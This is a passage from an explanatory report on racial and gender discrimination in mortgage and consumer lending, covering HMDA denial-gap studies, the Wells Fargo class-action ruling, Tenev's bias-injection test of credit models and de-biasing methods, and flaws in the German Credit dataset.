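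Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 points when calculated before rounding. Among applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when Bhutta and colleagues also held constant the credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and a few other factors. The remaining gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. These figures are close to those of Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, and the two studies differ more in how they interpret the remaining gaps than in their numbers.

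Bhutta and colleagues describe the two decisions on each application with two functions:

$$D_{\text{software}} = g(X, u) \qquad D_{\text{lender}} = h(X^*, u, w, r) + e$$

Here $X$ is the information in HMDA data, such as the credit score, and $X^*$ is the same information after the lender has checked it. The software also uses information missing from HMDA data, such as savings, which is $u$. The lender may consider further factors $w$ and, illegally, race $r$. The last term, $e$, is human error.

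The software doesn't receive the applicant's race or neighborhood. If Black and white applicants with the same credit score, debts and other recorded figures get different recommendations on average, the difference must come from $u$, which the researchers never see. They found that the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded figures. The gap was larger at low credit scores, where the lenders' unexplained refusals of Black applicants were also most common. The gap shows that the applicants differed in something the software counts as risk, but not that the software predicts default equally well for both groups.

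Hidden risk can explain the 2-point gap only if lenders judge savings and similar factors more strictly than the software does, because the gap already compares applicants with the same recommendation. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its refusals of white applicants with given finances. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for Asian (correlation 0.65), Black (0.63) and Hispanic (0.5) applicants. The gaps were close to zero at the least strict lenders.

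Bhutta and colleagues also checked whether strict lenders simply attracted riskier applicants, and found no sign of it. Among 48 lenders whose loans they could follow, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers fall 60 days behind within a year, even when the borrowers' recorded finances were similar. The researchers concluded that strict but race-neutral standards cause at least part of the 1 to 2 point gap, so the gap overstates disparate treatment.

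The correlation could also arise without any difference in hidden risk if lenders discriminated in proportion to how often they refused people. Suppose one lender refuses 4% of white applicants and 5% of comparable Black applicants, while a stricter lender refuses 12% and 15%. Both refuse Black applicants 25% more often, but the gap is 1 percentage point at the first lender and 3 points at the second.

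The argument is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software recommended approval for them about as often as for white applicants with the same recorded figures, so savings and the other factors in $u$ are unlikely to explain their gaps. Lenders often attributed these refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Some applicants may have had complicated paperwork, but a loan officer can also help one applicant find a missing document and leave another to find it alone. Bhutta and colleagues found in survey data that minority borrowers received worse service, although the survey covered only people who got a loan.

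Other tests found little evidence of prejudice. The unexplained gaps were no larger in counties where a few lenders dominated and faced less competition. They were somewhat larger in areas where people made more racist Google searches, but the gaps in the software's recommendations were also larger there. This suggests that differences in hidden risk were larger in those areas too.

On balance, the evidence supports a large fall in disparate treatment since the Boston study, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining 2-point gap has causes other than disparate treatment. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the underwriting software had approved, and more likely to approve white applicants whom it had not. If every lender had followed the software, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points. Software that has no data on race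 can produce a gap that large because the applicants' finances differ so much.

### Debt and income as neutral controls or as effects of past discrimination

The financial differences that "explain" most of the gap may themselves result from discrimination. If employers underpaid a Black applicant, or lenders refused the applicant's parents a mortgage, the applicant may now have a lower income and a smaller down payment. In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026), a credit union executive and doctoral student, counts such differences as part of the harm. The analysis uses 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants.

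Rajamanickam splits the gap into a direct and an indirect part. Let $\mu(a,m)$ be the refusal rate for applicants of race $a$ with finances $m$, and let $P(m \mid a)$ be the share of that group with those finances. Leaving out an adjustment for neighborhood, the two parts are

$$\text{Direct} = \sum_m [\mu(\text{Black},m) - \mu(\text{white},m)]\,P(m \mid \text{white})$$

$$\text{Indirect} = \sum_m \mu(\text{Black},m)\,[P(m \mid \text{Black}) - P(m \mid \text{white})]$$

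The direct part of the gap is what would remain if Black applicants had white applicants' finances. The indirect part comes from the difference in finances. The invented lender at the start of the report refused 10% of strong files and 60% of weak ones in both groups, so the direct part of its gap is zero. Strong files made up 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the indirect part is 10% × (0.4 − 0.8) + 60% × (0.6 − 0.2), or 20 points, which is the whole gap.

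The gap in New York was 7.9 points after adjustment for neighborhood. Rajamanickam attributes 6.1 points, or about 77%, to finances. Debt ratios account for 2.4 points, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4 and loan-to-value ratios for 0.7. The direct part of the gap is 1.9 points.

Bhutta and colleagues' controls also removed just over three-quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants. They attribute that share to differences in credit risk and conclude that stricter enforcement of fair-lending law could do little to reduce it. Rajamanickam describes almost the same share as structural inequality passing through the loan decision. Neither set of records covers anything before the application, so the figures can't show which description is better. Rajamanickam assumes, without testing, that past discrimination shaped the applicants' finances. Bhutta and colleagues accept that it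 probably did in part, but they set out to measure only what lenders add. Someone deciding whether to prosecute a lender needs that measure, but the whole gap is needed to estimate how many Black families are shut out of homeownership or what a model trained on these decisions would reproduce.

The New York estimates are less reliable than the federal ones. Rajamanickam used the public records, which lack credit scores, and had to guess the scores from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refusing the others. A control derived from the refusal can hide unequal treatment, as with the Boston survey's question about credit guidelines. The margin of error on the direct part runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

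The 1.9-point figure may include the effect of savings and other factors missing from the records, so Rajamanickam is too confident in calling it a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

### The Wells Fargo lawsuit

In February 2022 Christopher Williams, a Black borrower from Georgia, sued Wells Fargo for discrimination in mortgage lending. Bloomberg then reported, using public HMDA data, that the bank had approved 47% of Black applicants for refinancing in 2020, compared with 71% at other lenders combined. Five more lawsuits followed within months, and the court merged all six in January 2023, according to the entry *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive of court cases. The plaintiffs accused the bank of "digital redlining" through its underwriting software.

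Bloomberg's comparison was a reason to investigate, but it could not show why Wells Fargo differed. Applicants at one lender may have much weaker finances than applicants at another. Across the ten lenders in Chernin and colleagues' sample, for example, the gap between the shares of Black and white applicants with very high debts varied considerably.

The lawsuit gave the plaintiffs access to the bank's records. They asked the court to certify a class action and expected the class to have at least 119,100 members. For the main damages claims, they narrowed the class to minority applicants whom the bank had refused even though an automated system or the bank's own credit model had approved them. Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a regression that controlled for the main underwriting factors and still found a significant gap in approval rates. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely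 accepted the calculation. She testified that "you will almost always find an underwriting disparity, on average, for minorities", but that only a review of individual files could show whether the bank had wrongly refused people.

In August 2025 Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to certify the class (*Order re Class Certification*, 2025). Plaintiffs claiming disparate impact have to show that the policy they challenge causes the disparity. Donato found that these plaintiffs had no classwide evidence of this. They had shown that every application passed through the bank's system and that the outcomes were unequal, but not how the system made them unequal.

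The system's largest component contained 14,000 rules and used more than 1,300 pieces of data to place each application in a risk class. The bank's credit model was a separate scorecard, simple enough to calculate by hand, and a human underwriter made the final decision. The plaintiffs said the bank itself had identified three possible proxies for race in the scorecard: serious negative marks, the average age of the applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. They argued that any of these could be causing the gap. Donato replied that the plaintiffs had to prove that one of them was.

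A regression on past decisions is poorly suited to finding the rule behind a gap in approvals, since it only measures the gap left after the controls. Recalculating the applicants' scores without one of the suspected proxies would be more informative, but it would still leave out the underwriter's judgment. File reviews are also limited because, as the Boston records showed, nearly every refused application contains some fault that could justify the refusal.

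ABA Banking Journal's *Class certification denied in mortgage discrimination lawsuit against Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that the bank had blamed any disparity on wider inequality in society rather than its own conduct. Donato did not rule on that argument or on whether the bank had discriminated. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Dennis Ellis, complained in National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case* that the bank could escape accountability on a procedural issue. The named plaintiffs could still take their own claims to trial, unless the bank won its pending request for judgment without a trial. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in its July 2026 docket update.

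Wells Fargo has settled a separate lawsuit in which shareholders accused the bank's leaders of mismanagement through discriminatory hiring and lending. A judge approved the $110 million settlement in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026). It includes a $100 million mortgage assistance fund for borrowers with low and moderate incomes, which is not reserved for applicants the bank refused.

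Other plaintiffs have had mixed results. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a Black homebuyer's proposed class action, which had cited HMDA data on approval rates and fees. Four days later, an appeals court revived a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union that had followed a CNN investigation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026). The Navy Federal case was at a much earlier stage than the Wells Fargo case, in which the plaintiffs had already been able to gather evidence from the bank. The appeals court was considering whether the trial judge had rejected the class too soon, based on the complaint alone.

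## A test that added bias to real mortgage records

The Boston study and the newer HMDA data are both disputed because nobody knows which refusals in the records were unfair. This also makes it hard to study what a model learns from the records. If a model trained on real decisions refuses Hispanic applicants more often than others, it may have copied the loan officers' prejudice or picked up real differences in finances. Tenev, an OCC economist who co-wrote the nationwide analysis of denial gaps, got around this problem in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024). The paper adds unfair refusals to real records, which makes it possible to check each model against the original decisions.

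### Adding a known bias

Tenev took 2,067,993 applications from 2018 for conventional 30-year home purchase loans. Hispanic and Latino applicants made up 7.2% of the sample. Lenders had refused 9.5% of them and 6.2% of everyone else. Tenev picked approved Hispanic applicants at random and changed their approvals to refusals until the group's refusal rate doubled to about 19%. These percentages imply about 14,300 changed decisions, or roughly one in ten of the group's original approvals. Tenev left the decisions for all other applicants unchanged.

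Tenev then trained XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, to predict the altered decisions. A lender would do much the same if it automated its loan officers' judgment, as Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of doing. The features were the credit score, income, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, several details of the property, and its state and county. They did not include ethnicity. Tenev trained the model on 80% of the applications and tested it on the other 20%, with a cut-off chosen to refuse 7.2% of all applicants, the same share as in the altered records.

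The refusal rate for Hispanic applicants was 9.5% in the original records and 19.3% in the altered ones. The model refused 17.3% of Hispanic applicants in the test, so it reproduced about 80% of the increase. This figure is approximate because a model trained on the original decisions would not have refused exactly 9.5% either.

However, the model didn't refuse the same people. Tenev measured how well it ranked applicants using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused applicant gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen approved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among Hispanic applicants, the AUC was 0.765 for the original decisions but 0.626 for the altered ones. The model could not identify the reversed approvals because Tenev had chosen them at random. It could only learn that applicants with certain features, which were more common among Hispanic applicants,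 were refused more often.

### How the bias passes through other features

An invented example with two features shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 other applicants live in two counties, North and South, with 80% of the Hispanic applicants in South and 80% of the others in North. Half of each group in each county has high debts. Fair loan officers would refuse 10% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts, wherever they live. The actual loan officers refuse an extra 20 out of every 100 Hispanic applicants at both debt levels.

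| County | Debts | Hispanic share | Refused by fair officers | Refused by biased officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Low | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| North | High | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| South | Low | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| South | High | 80% | 30% | 46% |

In the bottom row, for example, the biased officers refuse 50% of the Hispanic applicants and 30% of the others, which averages 46%. A model that has only debts and county as features can fit the last column exactly:

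$$\text{chance of refusal} = 14\% + 20\%\times(\text{high debts}) + 12\%\times(\text{South})$$

The biased officers ignored county, but the model gives it a weight of 12 points because Hispanic applicants are 60 percentage points more common in South, and 60% of the 20-point bias is 12 points. If the model had ethnicity as a feature, it would assign the 20 points to ethnicity and give county no weight.

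If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of refusal is above 40%, it refuses everyone in South with high debts, which is 400 of the 1,000 Hispanic applicants and 100 of the 1,000 others. The gap is 30 points, larger than the 20-point gap that the loan officers created. Hispanic applicants with low debts are no longer refused, but the other group's high-debt applicants in South lose their loans because of where they live. With a cut-off of 30%, the model would refuse everyone with high debts in both counties, and the gap would disappear. How much bias a model passes on therefore depends on the cut-off as well as on how closely the features track ethnicity.

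Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, show the same thing with interest rates. In their example, fair clerks set a rate of $\beta_0 - x_1$, where $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary, and biased clerks add an amount $z$ that depends on race. If analysts train a model without race but with a proxy $x_2$, such as an encoded zip code, it learns

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 + r x_2$$

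where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and race. The stronger the correlation, the more the model charges people for their zip code.

A common audit would miss this kind of bias. A group-blind model gives the same score to any two applicants with the same features, so its adjusted denial gap is zero when the auditor holds all those features constant. Tenev warns against concluding from this that either the model or the decisions it was trained on were unbiased.

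### Three ways to repair the model

The simplest fix, leaving out ethnicity, removed only about a fifth of the added gap. Tenev compared it with three methods that use ethnicity during training but still give the same score to any two applicants with the same features.

**Averaging over groups.** Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for regression, and Tenev adapted it to XGBoost. The analyst first trains a model with ethnicity as a feature, so that other features don't have to stand in for it. The analyst then scores every applicant as a member of each group in turn and averages the results. If $a(x,g)$ is the predicted chance of approval for someone with features $x$ in group $g$, and $\pi_g$ is the group's share of all applicants, the repaired score is

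$$a_{\text{avg}}(x) = \sum_g \pi_g\, a(x,g)$$

In the two-county example, the model that includes ethnicity predicts a 10% chance of refusal, plus 20 percentage points for high debts and 20 for being Hispanic. Half the applicants are Hispanic, so averaging its predictions over ethnicity gives everyone a 20% chance, plus 20 points for high debts. These scores are all 10 points too high, but they rank applicants as the fair officers would. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that averaging recovers the fair scores, apart from a constant, if the bias adds a fixed amount for each group and the model can fit the decisions accurately.

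**Taking the most favorable prediction.** In this method, which Tenev introduced, the analyst again scores each applicant as a member of every group but keeps the highest chance of approval:

$$a_{\text{max}}(x) = \gamma \max_g a(x,g)$$

Taking the maximum raises the scores, and the factor $\gamma$ can scale them back down. The lender then refuses only people the model would refuse regardless of their group. In the example, everyone gets the prediction for a non-Hispanic applicant, which matches the fair officers' rates exactly.

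This method can also help when a feature is a weaker warning sign in a minority group. In the original records, lenders refused 75% of Hispanic applicants with debt ratios above 80%, compared with 80% of other applicants with ratios that high. An average weighted by population would barely reflect that difference, because Hispanic applicants are a small share of the total. The added bias made this advantage hard to test, since 97% of Hispanic applicants received the non-Hispanic prediction. When Tenev trained the model on the original decisions, 18% of Hispanic applicants got a better score as Hispanic applicants than as non-Hispanic applicants.

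**Penalizing association with the group.** Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues (2020), in *FairXGBoost*, developed this method at American Express. It changes the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = H(y,a) - \mu H(g,a), \qquad H(t,a) = -\sum_i \left[t_i\log a_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-a_i)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an approval, $g$ is 1 for a member of the majority group, and $a$ is the predicted chance of approval. The cross-entropy $H$ grows as the predictions move away from the values in its first argument. Training therefore favors predictions that are close to the decisions but a poor guide to group membership. A larger $\mu$ gives more weight to making them a poor guide to group membership, and Tenev set it to 0.2.

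For a model flexible enough to fit every combination of features, minimizing this quantity usually gives a score of

$$a(x) = \frac{\bar{y}(x) - \mu\,\bar{g}(x)}{1-\mu}$$

where $\bar{y}(x)$ is the approval rate among applicants with features $x$ and $\bar{g}(x)$ is the majority's share of them. The formula lowers the score for features that are common in the majority, whether or not they carried any bias. In the two-county example, a $\mu$ of 0.2 happens to cancel the 20-point bias exactly. If the bias had been only 10 points, the same $\mu$ would overcorrect, and high-debt applicants in North would score 7.5 points lower than those in South. A lender doesn't know how biased its records are, so it can't choose $\mu$ this way. Tenev calls the choice of 0.2 "somewhat arbitrary".

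The table compares the results for the first version of the test, in which Tenev reversed approvals at random.

| | Hispanic applicants refused | Other applicants refused | AUC for the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 9.5% | 6.2% | – |
| Altered records | 19.3% | 6.2% | – |
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favorable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
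| Penalty | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |

The penalty came closest to equal refusal rates, but it made the model much worse at ranking applicants. Of all the methods, the model trained with the penalty refused the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved and the fewest applicants whom lenders had actually refused. Averaging and taking the most favorable prediction each removed nearly 60% of the added gap without making the ranking worse.

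Part of the remaining gap comes from the cut-off. Every model was set to refuse 7.2% of applicants, although lenders had originally refused only 6.5%. Even a perfect ranking would have produced too many refusals, and averaging shifted some of them to non-Hispanic applicants, whose refusal rate rose from 6.2% to 6.7%. A lender that suspects unfair refusals in its records would therefore need to reconsider both how many applicants it refuses and how it ranks them.

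A lender also can't find the best repair by checking which model fits its own records best. Leaving out ethnicity gave a better AUC than averaging for the altered decisions (0.776 against 0.770), but a slightly worse one for the original decisions. Tenev gives no margins of error, so the differences of 0.001 in the table mean little. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because a model that removes the bias must make predictions that differ from the biased decisions.

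### When the bias works through location

In a second version of the test, Tenev changed approvals to refusals in the census tracts with the largest Hispanic shares until the number of added refusals matched that in the first version. These refusals affected everyone in those tracts, including some non-Hispanic applicants, as redlining would.

In the two-county example, suppose loan officers refuse an extra 20 out of every 100 applicants in South, regardless of ethnicity. A model with both features then puts the 20 points on county and none on ethnicity. Changing an applicant's ethnicity no longer changes the score, so repairs that average over ethnic groups, or take the most favorable of them, remove none of the bias. Averaging over county does remove it, because everyone then gets the same 10 points.

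Tenev's results followed this pattern. Leaving out ethnicity again failed to remove the bias, even though the model had only the applicant's county and not the much smaller census tract. Using the more favorable of the predictions for the two ethnic groups left about two-thirds of the added refusals of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity removed far more of the bias and still identified many of the applicants whom lenders had actually refused.

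The comparison favors averaging because Tenev knew that location carried the bias and chose the variables accordingly, whereas a lender would have to guess. Averaging over county also discards any legitimate information it contains, such as the state of the local job market. Adding county to the most-favorable method's list wouldn't work, since almost every applicant would be approved in the most favorable of so many counties.

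### How far the test applies to real lending

Tenev added almost 10 points of bias, much more than anything in the recent evidence on real lenders. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found a gap of under 2 points between Hispanic and white applicants with similar finances. The experiment therefore shows that a group-blind model can copy a large bias in mortgage decisions, but we can't use the 80% figure to estimate how much of a real lender's bias a model would copy.

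Real bias is also unlikely to be random. In Boston, the gap was largest among applicants with weak credit. Unfair refusals of that kind would look more like ordinary refusals, and a model might attribute them to debts or credit scores instead of location. The original decisions may contain such refusals too. Tenev uses those decisions as a baseline without claiming that they were fair, so a repair that recovered them perfectly would also restore any discrimination in them. The test covers only models trained on approvals, not those trained on repayment.

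The result probably also depends on how well the features identify the group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025) ran a similar test on seven datasets from outside mortgage lending. They changed favorable labels to unfavorable ones for a disadvantaged group, trained models without the group as a feature, and tested them on unaltered data. They then compared the share of deserving people in each group who got a favorable prediction.

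In census data on income, the other features predicted a person's sex well, with an AUC of 0.93. Changing 20% of women's favorable labels widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 points. In data on employment, where the other features predicted race poorly (an AUC of 0.68), the same change left the racial gap at 5 points. Even changing every favorable label in the disadvantaged group raised it only to 9. The bias still did damage in the employment data, but to both groups, because the model could not tell them apart well. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing features correlated with the group weakened the effect of the altered labels.

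### Other repairs on HMDA data

Most other tests of repairs on HMDA data lack Tenev's known baseline, so they can measure whether approval rates become more equal but not whether the right people get approved. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained a model on 2019 records and concluded that it amplified racial bias. Black applicants' approval rate was 46% of other applicants' rate in the records but only 33% in the predictions. But the gap in percentage points hardly changed, from 21.5 to 22.6. The ratio fell mainly because the model approved fewer people in both groups.

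Zou and Khern-am-nuai then reweighted and relabeled the training data to equalize approval rates. This cut the model's approval gap from 17.4 points to 1.5, while accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.4%. They argue that the change left everyone worse off, including the lender, because the model approved about 16,500 more applicants whom lenders had refused. But this argument assumes that every past refusal was correct, which is in doubt. They also note that the average loan to approved Black applicants fell, but this could be because the newly approved applicants had asked for smaller loans. The sample is also unusual because 62% of its applications ended in refusal.

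*Fighting discrimination in mortgage lending* (Zewe, 2022) describes DualFair, a method for reducing bias that changes the training data before any model is trained on it. Its developers at MIT divided 2019 HMDA records into subgroups by race, ethnicity and sex, then duplicated some records and deleted others to even out the subgroups' sizes and approval rates. They also removed any record whose predicted outcome changed when they altered the applicant's race, ethnicity or sex. Predictions became fairer in four of the six states they tested, according to a measure they had devised themselves. Evening out approval rates treats the whole gap between subgroups as bias, including any part that comes from differences in applicants' finances.

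*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) alters the training data more selectively, to resemble a world without unfair effects of race. The researchers could compare their results with that world in simulations, but for 83,808 real applications from Wisconsin in 2022, they had to approximate it using their own assumptions about how race affects the other variables.

A lender can also choose a different model without changing its data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of model on 2021 HMDA data for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the lender the highest expected loan value when race was left out, but it also refused more Black applicants. Several models refused fewer Black applicants when race was included, so leaving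 it out doesn't necessarily protect them. But Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved borrower had repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted, so their estimates of what each model would earn are weak evidence. They also report that in earlier work, a training method that matches the distributions of predictions across groups reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

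Even models of the same type can differ because training involves random choices, so a lender can train many equally accurate versions and keep the one with the smallest approval gap. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose stopping once the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is at most $c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of training it and $b$ is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. On credit and housing data, each new model improved the result by only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. This makes the search inexpensive, but all the versions learn from the same past decisions, and the smallest gap among them may still include much of the original bias.

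Tenev's more effective repairs require each applicant's ethnicity during training, and Tenev takes no position on whether lenders may legally use it that way. Black and colleagues found that the legal tension around such data limits how fair-lending staff can change a model, and that their safest choice is often a less effective repair.

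## Women in loan records and in the models trained on them

Tenev added unfair refusals to mortgage records because nobody can tell which of the original refusals were unfair. Researchers in Chile and Turkey addressed the same problem by controlling the applications that loan officers saw. In both countries, officers treated women worse than men. Lending records would show this as a lower approval rate for women in Chile, but only as worse loan terms in Turkey.

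### Experiments with loan officers in Chile and Turkey

Men and women in Chile ask for different loans, which makes them hard to compare using ordinary loan records. Montoya and Undurraga (2020) report in *Discriminacion de genero en el mercado de creditos de consumo* that women made 43% of the requests for consumer loans in 2018 and asked for half as much as men on average. Women also paid 15% higher interest rates, even though they repaid better.

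In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) recruited real borrowers, balanced between men and women, and gave each a randomly chosen loan request to remove the difference between men's and women's requests. The borrowers submitted these requests to a representative sample of loan officers from Chilean banks. Women's approval rate was 18% lower than men's, so if the officers had approved 50% of the men's requests, they would have approved 41% of the women's. *Bad Taste* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put the difference at 14.8%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

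Random assignment made the requests comparable, but it didn't ensure that the men and women had identical finances. Montoya and colleagues had measured each officer's preference for men or women before the experiment, and they attribute most of the difference in approvals to officers who preferred men. If the women's finances had been the reason, the other officers should also have refused women more often than men.

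Economists call this taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, by contrast, a lender uses sex as a signal of risk. That would make little sense in Chile, where women repay more often than men, according to official figures. We would also expect women to repay more often if loan officers held them to a stricter standard, but, as with default rates in Boston, the difference doesn't prove that the officers did so.

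*Discriminatory Lending* (Brock and De Haas, 2023) reports an experiment with 334 loan officers in Turkey. Each officer judged eight real applications from small businesses, according to MicroCapital. The researchers randomly varied only the applicant's sex, so some officers saw a file as a man's and others saw the same file as a woman's. This comparison is cleaner than the Chilean one, but the officers were deciding in an experiment, not in their daily work.

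The officers approved men and women equally often, but they were 26% more likely to require a guarantor when the file carried a woman's name. A guarantor promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. The Economic Research Forum (2019), summarizing an earlier version of the study that put the figure at 30%, reports that the difference was concentrated among young, inexperienced and gender-biased officers.

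An auditor has to compare loan terms as well as approval rates to find this kind of discrimination, because approval rates alone would show no problem at this bank. Some women may not find a guarantor, and the bank might record their applications as withdrawn. If a woman does find one, the bank records an approved loan with a guarantor attached. If the guarantor covers missed payments, the loan will look safer than it would have been without one. A model trained on such records could also use the guarantor column as a proxy for sex.

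### Why German Credit cannot show how models treat women

Researchers who test fairness methods on loan data have relied heavily on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, lists it among the three most used datasets. The features include how much the borrower had in savings, how long they had been in their current job and whether the loan had a guarantor. The label is "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" otherwise.

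The dataset combines sex and marital status in a single column. The documentation released with it in 1994 described each code as covering only men or only women, so researchers used the codes to work out each borrower's sex. Hurlin and colleagues, for example, count 310 women and 690 men, with default rates of 35.2% and 27.7%. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) reports the same difference as women being 27% more likely than men to have a "bad" label.

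In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction of the German credit data based on German-language sources. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's description of the corrected data, *South German Credit* (2019), one code covers both single men and women who are not single. The old documentation had described this code as women only. No other column gives the borrower's sex, so nobody can separate the two groups. The code table also doesn't list widowed women under any of the female categories.

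The 310 supposed women therefore include an unknown number of single men, which could even reverse the published result. Suppose 155 of the 310 are women, and that 39 of these women and 70 of the 155 single men defaulted. The total would match the 109 defaults in the data, but the women's default rate would be about 25%, lower than the 27.7% for the supposed men. Hurlin and colleagues also found that the supposed women were younger, had spent less time in their jobs and were less likely to own a home, but the same might well be true of a group that includes many single men.

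The error affects conclusions about women more than it affects the fairness methods. Hurlin and colleagues trained six types of model on the data. When they left out sex, most of the models passed their fairness tests, but a neural network did not give the two groups equal chances of a favorable prediction. A decision tree with slightly different settings also failed. They repaired the tree by treating every borrower as having no telephone, which reduced the gap to a size that chance could easily explain. The tree's AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. This shows that the method can even out predictions between two groups, and Hurlin and colleagues repeated their analysis on a larger dataset. But nobody knows which borrowers in the first dataset are women, so the result doesn't show that the repaired tree treats women fairly.

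Many researchers kept using the column after the correction. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits it into separate columns for sex and marital status. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still lists gender among the dataset's attributes and calls the dataset a reliable benchmark. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises treating experiments that extract sex from the column as "noisy at best".

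Another problem is that the sample includes only people who received a loan from the bank. A "good" label means that the borrower repaid, not that the bank approved an application, so the records don't show whether the bank refused women unfairly. If the bank had accepted only the safest women, a model trained on its records could learn that women are good risks even though the bank had discriminated against them.

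The second problem is that the sample contains far more bad loans than the bank's real business did, in order to give models enough defaults to learn from. This changes the size of any gap between groups. If $p$ is a group's real default rate and $p'$ is its rate in the sample, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $k$ is how many times more likely a bad loan was to enter the sample than a good one. Suppose 5% of the bank's loans really went bad. To reach 30% in the sample, $k$ has to be about 8.1. Two groups with real default rates of 4% and 6% would then have rates of 25% and 34% in the sample, and a gap of 2 percentage points would have grown to 9. A model trained on this sample without a correction would also greatly overestimate everyone's risk.

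### Whether other features reveal a borrower's sex

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained logistic regression and XGBoost models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan to predict which customers would default. The records list sex separately from marital status. The models did well on standard fairness measures, making favorable predictions about equally often for men and women.

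Navya and colleagues then tried to predict each customer's sex from the other features. Their best model had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Age and marital status helped most, but the credit limit and the size of recent bills also helped somewhat. Navya and colleagues conclude that models that predict default discriminate through these proxies even when they pass the usual tests.

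The evidence for this is modest. Being able to guess a customer's sex slightly better than chance doesn't show that a default model uses the information against women. In the tests by Ceccon and colleagues, models reproduced very little of the added bias when the features predicted a person's group about this poorly. Navya and colleagues also don't compare predicted and actual default rates for each sex, which would show whether the models overestimate women's risk.

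The credit limit deserves more attention because it reflects an earlier decision by the bank. It influenced the default predictions in several of the models, though usually less than the customer's latest repayment status. If the bank gave women lower limits than men with similar finances, a new model would treat those lower limits as facts about the customers. The Taiwanese data don't show whether this happened.

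### How leaving out sex can hurt women

A model that can't tell women from men may also put women at a disadvantage if they repay better than men whose files look the same. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so an insurer that charges both the same price overcharges women.

*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, explains how this works in lending with an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five. The figures below are invented to fit that example. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 10%, and 80% of its past borrowers at each level of experience were men.

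| Work experience | Men's default rate | Women's default rate | Prediction without sex | Prediction without sex, after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 12% | 7% | 11% | 9.5% |
| Five years | 7% | 4% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

If the model includes sex, the lender refuses only the men among applicants with three years of experience. Without sex, the model predicts an 11% default rate for everyone with three years, because most of the past borrowers in its training data were men. The lender then also refuses the women, although their actual default rate of 7% is well within its limit.

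The loss is larger if women tend to have less experience. Suppose 60 out of 100 women who apply have three years of experience and 40 have five, while 30 out of 100 men have three years and 70 have five. Leaving out sex raises the number of women refused from none to 60, about 56 of whom would have repaid. The number of men refused stays at 30.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on a large public dataset of non-mortgage loans in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. The data came from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They simulated three kinds of law:

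- Singapore lets lenders collect data on applicants' sex and use it in their models.
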